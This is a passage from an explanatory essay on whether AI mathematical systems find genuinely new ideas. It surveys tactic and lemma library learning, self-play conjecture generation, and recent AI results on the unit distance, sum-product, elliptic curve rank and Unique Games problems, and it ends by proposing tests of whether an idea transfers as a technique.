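2. It rewrites the programs it found in many equivalent ways, looks for shared pieces and adds the ones that compress best to the library.
3. It trains the network on the solved tasks and on made-up tasks, which it gets by running random programs built from the library.

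Each round can use the functions from earlier rounds. When DreamCoder learned to sort lists, it built a function that filters a list, used it to build one that finds the largest number, and used that to build one that finds the nth largest. A sorting program could then list the largest number, the second largest and so on. On 60 formulas from physics and mathematics, DreamCoder first learned basic vector operations and eventually found 93% of the formulas.

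Peano, by Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman (2023), did something similar for school algebra. Its rules are so basic that even solving a simple equation takes many steps. Existing reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve the harder problems from five sections of Khan Academy's algebra course. After Poesia and Goodman let the program turn recurring parts of its own solutions into tactics, it solved all of them. They also used the tactics to order the problems, starting with those that need only basic tactics, and the result was close to Khan Academy's own order. New copies of the program learned faster when they followed this order.

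School algebra is much more regular than most formal proofs, so *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) provides a better test. It describes TacMiner, which searches existing Rocq proofs, including those of the verified compiler CompCert. Two people may write the same argument in a different order, or with unrelated steps in between, so TacMiner draws each proof as a graph that shows which steps depend on which, and looks for parts that recur in the graphs.

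TacMiner found about three times as many tactics as an older method and shortened the proofs by 26% in total, compared with 9% for the older method. In a small test on 50 proofs, the automatic prover Copra proved 2.7 times as many theorems with the new tactics. A human programmer could have written these tactics, but apparently no one had.

All these systems can turn proof steps into named techniques only if the steps have already appeared several times. A brilliant step that appears in just one proof doesn't compress anything, so library learning doesn't add it to the library.

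### Libraries of lemmas that nobody reuses

A language model can write a lemma before any proof has used it. LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system for Isabelle, prompts a model to suggest useful lemmas, stores the ones Isabelle accepts in a library, and has the model write more general versions. The system can then retrieve these lemmas for other problems. Huajian Xin and colleagues reported that the library raised the system's success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%.

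Other researchers found little sign that the library worked as intended. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examines the records of LEGO-Prover's runs, in which it learned over 20,000 lemmas. The paper also tests a version without sharing, in which each problem starts with its own empty library, and this version did about as well as the original. The comparison covered only 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each, so it could have missed a small benefit from sharing.

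A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), also considers a looser kind of reuse, in which the model copies part of an old lemma and edits it. The paper reports that LEGO-Prover does use lemmas in its proofs, but it presents evidence against both direct and loose reuse from one problem to another. So the lemmas seem to have been useful steps in particular proofs rather than new proof techniques.

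Some later systems don't try to share lemmas between problems; Seed-Prover, for example, starts a new pool for each one. *DreamProver* (2026) goes back to a permanent library, but keeps merging similar lemmas, making them more general, and deleting others. This change makes sense if few of LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas were general enough to help with a second problem.

### Systems that set their own problems

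AlphaProof learned from problems that people wrote and from variants of them. A prover that could come up with its own theorems would never run out of problems to train on.

Minimo, which Poesia, David Broman and colleagues introduced in 2024, begins with an untrained network and a few axioms, such as those of arithmetic. The network writes a conjecture one symbol at a time, while another program blocks any symbol that would make the statement ill-formed. The network then tries to prove the conjecture. Failed attempts usually prove other facts along the way, and Minimo trains the network on these as if they had been the goal. It measures a theorem's difficulty by how low a probability the network assigned to the proof it found, and trains the network to write conjectures that are difficult but provable. Over several rounds the conjectures got harder, and the network also got better at proving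 theorems that people had written.

The Self-play Theorem Prover, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma (2025), applies a similar loop to a language model that already knows some mathematics. The model reads a known theorem, writes a related conjecture and attempts to prove it many times. If only a few of the attempts succeed, the conjecture becomes a training example for writing conjectures. The proofs become training examples for proving. This helps because expert iteration stalls when the remaining problems are too hard for the model. The Self-play Theorem Prover proved 28.5% of the problems in a large Lean collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result, which came from expert iteration.

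Neither system produces a technique that someone could write down. Whatever the network has learned is spread through its weights.

Both reward difficulty, which is a poor substitute for what mathematicians find interesting. A model could make a theorem harder by joining two unrelated theorems with "and", or by asking for the last ten digits of an enormous product. Dong and Ma also discarded conjectures that were long compared with their proofs, but a short statement with a long, tedious proof would still pass. How often later proofs use a lemma is closer to what mathematicians care about, but nobody knows it when the lemma is new, and it depends on what people decide to work on next.

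People can also write down rules for what is interesting. Douglas Lenat did so in the 1970s for his program AM, which began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and a couple of hundred rules of thumb. One rule was that a concept deserves attention if it has some examples but not too many. AM reached the prime numbers and the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing good ideas. Lenat thought this was because his rules were about sets, and AM had no way to develop equally good ones for numbers.

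### What was new in the unit distance disproof?

AI systems in 2026 have solved problems that stumped mathematicians for decades, and these solutions should be better evidence about new ideas. Mathematicians have examined one of them especially closely. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow as fast as n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above 0. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine mathematicians give a simplified version of the proof and their individual opinions of it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom et al., 2026).

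Erdős had used a square grid, rescaled so that some common distance becomes 1. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. At a distance of √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, it has 32. Each additional prime of the form 4k + 1 doubles the number of neighbors. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the longer distances require a larger grid. The number of neighbors therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

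The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field adds solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions, and its degree is the number of dimensions its whole numbers take up. In suitable fields, an ordinary prime such as 101 breaks into many smaller pieces, with more pieces in fields of higher degree. These pieces serve the same purpose as extra primes in Erdős's grid, but don't require ever larger numbers. The proof projects a block of the field's whole numbers onto the plane.

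The gain is a fixed power of n because the number of points and the number of neighbors per point both grow exponentially with the degree of the field. If a field of degree f gives n = Aᶠ points, each with about Bᶠ neighbors at distance 1, then each point has about n^(log B / log A) neighbors, and the total number of pairs at distance 1 is about n^(1 + log B / log A). The simplified proof gives an exponent for this total that is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, which is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture. A later construction of the same type raised the exponent to 1.014.

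Nearly all the ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build the fields, and others had used them for error-correcting codes and for packing spheres. Mathematicians had also counted points at distance 1 within a single field. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow in a problem about the plane.

This step was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick another field and take larger and larger blocks, but that this gives Erdős's old bound again for any field. The calculation gives no reason to try a whole sequence of fields. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Thomas Bloom says a mathematician would have needed time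 for the problem, a willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in number fields and enough knowledge of the theory behind them.

The nine disagree about how original the result is. Arul Shankar concludes that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes a group of experts like theirs would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they did studying the model's. Bloom is impressed but thinks some people in the field may be a little disappointed, since the disproof doesn't introduce powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. W. T. Gowers was relieved to learn the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, for much the same reason.

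### From one proof to a technique

*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) reused the idea within weeks of the unit distance result. The conjecture is about the sums and products you get by adding or multiplying every pair of numbers in a set, including each number with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture was that for a large set of n numbers, at least one of these counts is always close to n².

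Bloom and colleagues build their set by multiplying every member of one set by every member of another. The first behaves like evenly spaced numbers, which have few distinct sums, and the second like the powers of 2, which have few distinct products. Mathematicians had tried this with ordinary whole numbers, where it reduces the number of products too little to matter. In a field of degree d, it reduces the number of products by a factor of at least 2ᵈ. The set's size, n, also grows exponentially with d, so 2ᵈ is a fixed power of n, just as Bᶠ was in the unit distance problem.

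According to the paper, its authors were inspired by the OpenAI disproof to look again at number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma that replaced a more complicated result. They say the other main ideas and all the writing were their own.

By October, other mathematicians were studying the construction in its own right. In *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, Lemley and Chew (2026) call it a "lattice product construction" and prove that it can't produce a counterexample within any single number field, however large the set. A counterexample of this kind therefore needs number fields of growing degree. Terence Tao had already restated the unit distance constructions for other mathematicians in July, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026).

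Letting the degree of a number field grow is now a technique in this part of mathematics. People can state it apart from the original proof, use it on a different problem and say where it fails. A machine took the first step, but people did nearly all the work of turning it into something others can use. This doesn't show that a model couldn't have done that work.

### Elliptic curves: a record without a new idea

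An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Some of these equations have infinitely many solutions in fractions. The rank of the curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others, apart from finitely many exceptions. High ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

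Epoch AI, a research group, challenged AI to find an elliptic curve of rank 30. In *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, Epoch AI expressed the hope that if an AI succeeded, it would be because of "a useful new idea." In August 2026 Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. The record has since risen to 32.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves come from Elkies's 2006 technique, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way and looking for good curves among the slices. No useful new idea appeared. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist and one of the leading searchers, estimates that he and others have gone through about 10¹⁹ curves. Three had rank at least 32. Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, which extends the technique without replacing it.

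Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half expected someone to announce a new record every week to advertise an unpublished method. That didn't happen, and he sees no hint that anyone, human or computer, has such a method. His collaborator Blair Butler thinks settling whether ranks have an upper limit will take a new idea.

Epoch AI's reasoning was natural, but it shows the risk of using a hard problem to test for new ideas. The test relies on a guess, made in advance, that existing methods won't solve the problem, and search that needs less compute can make that guess wrong.

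### Unique Games: a new idea that people don't yet understand

The strongest candidate for a new idea is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every constraint links two variables, and each value of one variable leaves exactly one allowed value for the other. The claim is that it's NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the constraints can be satisfied together from puzzles where almost none can.

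Proofs in this area usually encode a value as a long string of bits, so that someone can tell whether the string is a valid encoding by reading only a few bits. The standard "long code" lists the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the value. A noise test picks two questions that are almost the same and checks that their answers agree, as they nearly always do in a valid encoding. A good code with a good test can be the main part of such a proof.

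Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, read the paper on the night OpenAI released it. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" through "some crazy recursive construction." It uses neither the long code nor a shorter variant that researchers had developed. She also found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. She had to ask another model what the noise test was supposed to achieve, and it put the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

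Moshkovitz knows the existing codes as well as anyone, so her judgment that this one is new is strong evidence. But she was giving a first impression, and she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who had heard rumors of the AI proof rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

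The same release includes a method for multiplying large n-by-n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps, which Aaronson describes as completely different from the approach behind the previous record. Like the claim about the new code, this claim concerns a single result. Lean can check that a proof using a strange code is correct, but not whether the code will be useful for other problems.

### How could we tell?

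Gowers's group in Cambridge informally measures how hard a proof is to find by considering the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possible hints. With t = 100, a 5-bit hint gives a difficulty of 132, while a 20-bit hint gives over a million.

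For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints such as looking for a counterexample, generalizing the known construction, and trying fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. A routine hint should take only a few bits. The first might take a single bit, though he would count it as more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample. He guesses that the total is fairly short. He suspects that a considerably longer hint would be needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances, which brought unexpected tools into the field and led to solutions of many other problems. He admits to "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured the length of either hint.

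Hint length measures how far a proof is from what experts already know, not whether its idea is useful for other problems. A proof could need a very long hint because it depends on a trick that works only once, while a simple idea with a short hint might solve fifty problems.

Researchers could test whether an idea is a technique by checking whether it transfers to other problems. They would write a description of the idea that doesn't mention the original problem, then have someone else choose unsolved problems where it might help. Two groups of solvers would get the same computing time, one with the description and the other with a list of the older papers that the idea builds on. If the first group solved clearly more problems, the idea would count as a technique. The solvers could be people or copies of a model, as long as the model's training data ended before the idea appeared. LEGO-Prover's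 critics ran a simple version of this test when they removed the shared library and saw almost no change.

A further test is needed to tell whether the machine has learned the technique. When a language model finds an idea while working on a problem, its weights usually don't change, so the idea lasts only if someone saves it in notes or a library, or uses it in later training. Researchers could give a retrained model new problems without notes and check whether it uses the idea where it applies. They would need to exclude papers in which people had explained the idea from its training data, because the model might otherwise have learned it from them. It's too late to do this for the unit distance idea with a model trained on recent papers, but it may still be possible for the Unique Games code if researchers act before people have worked out what it is and written it up.
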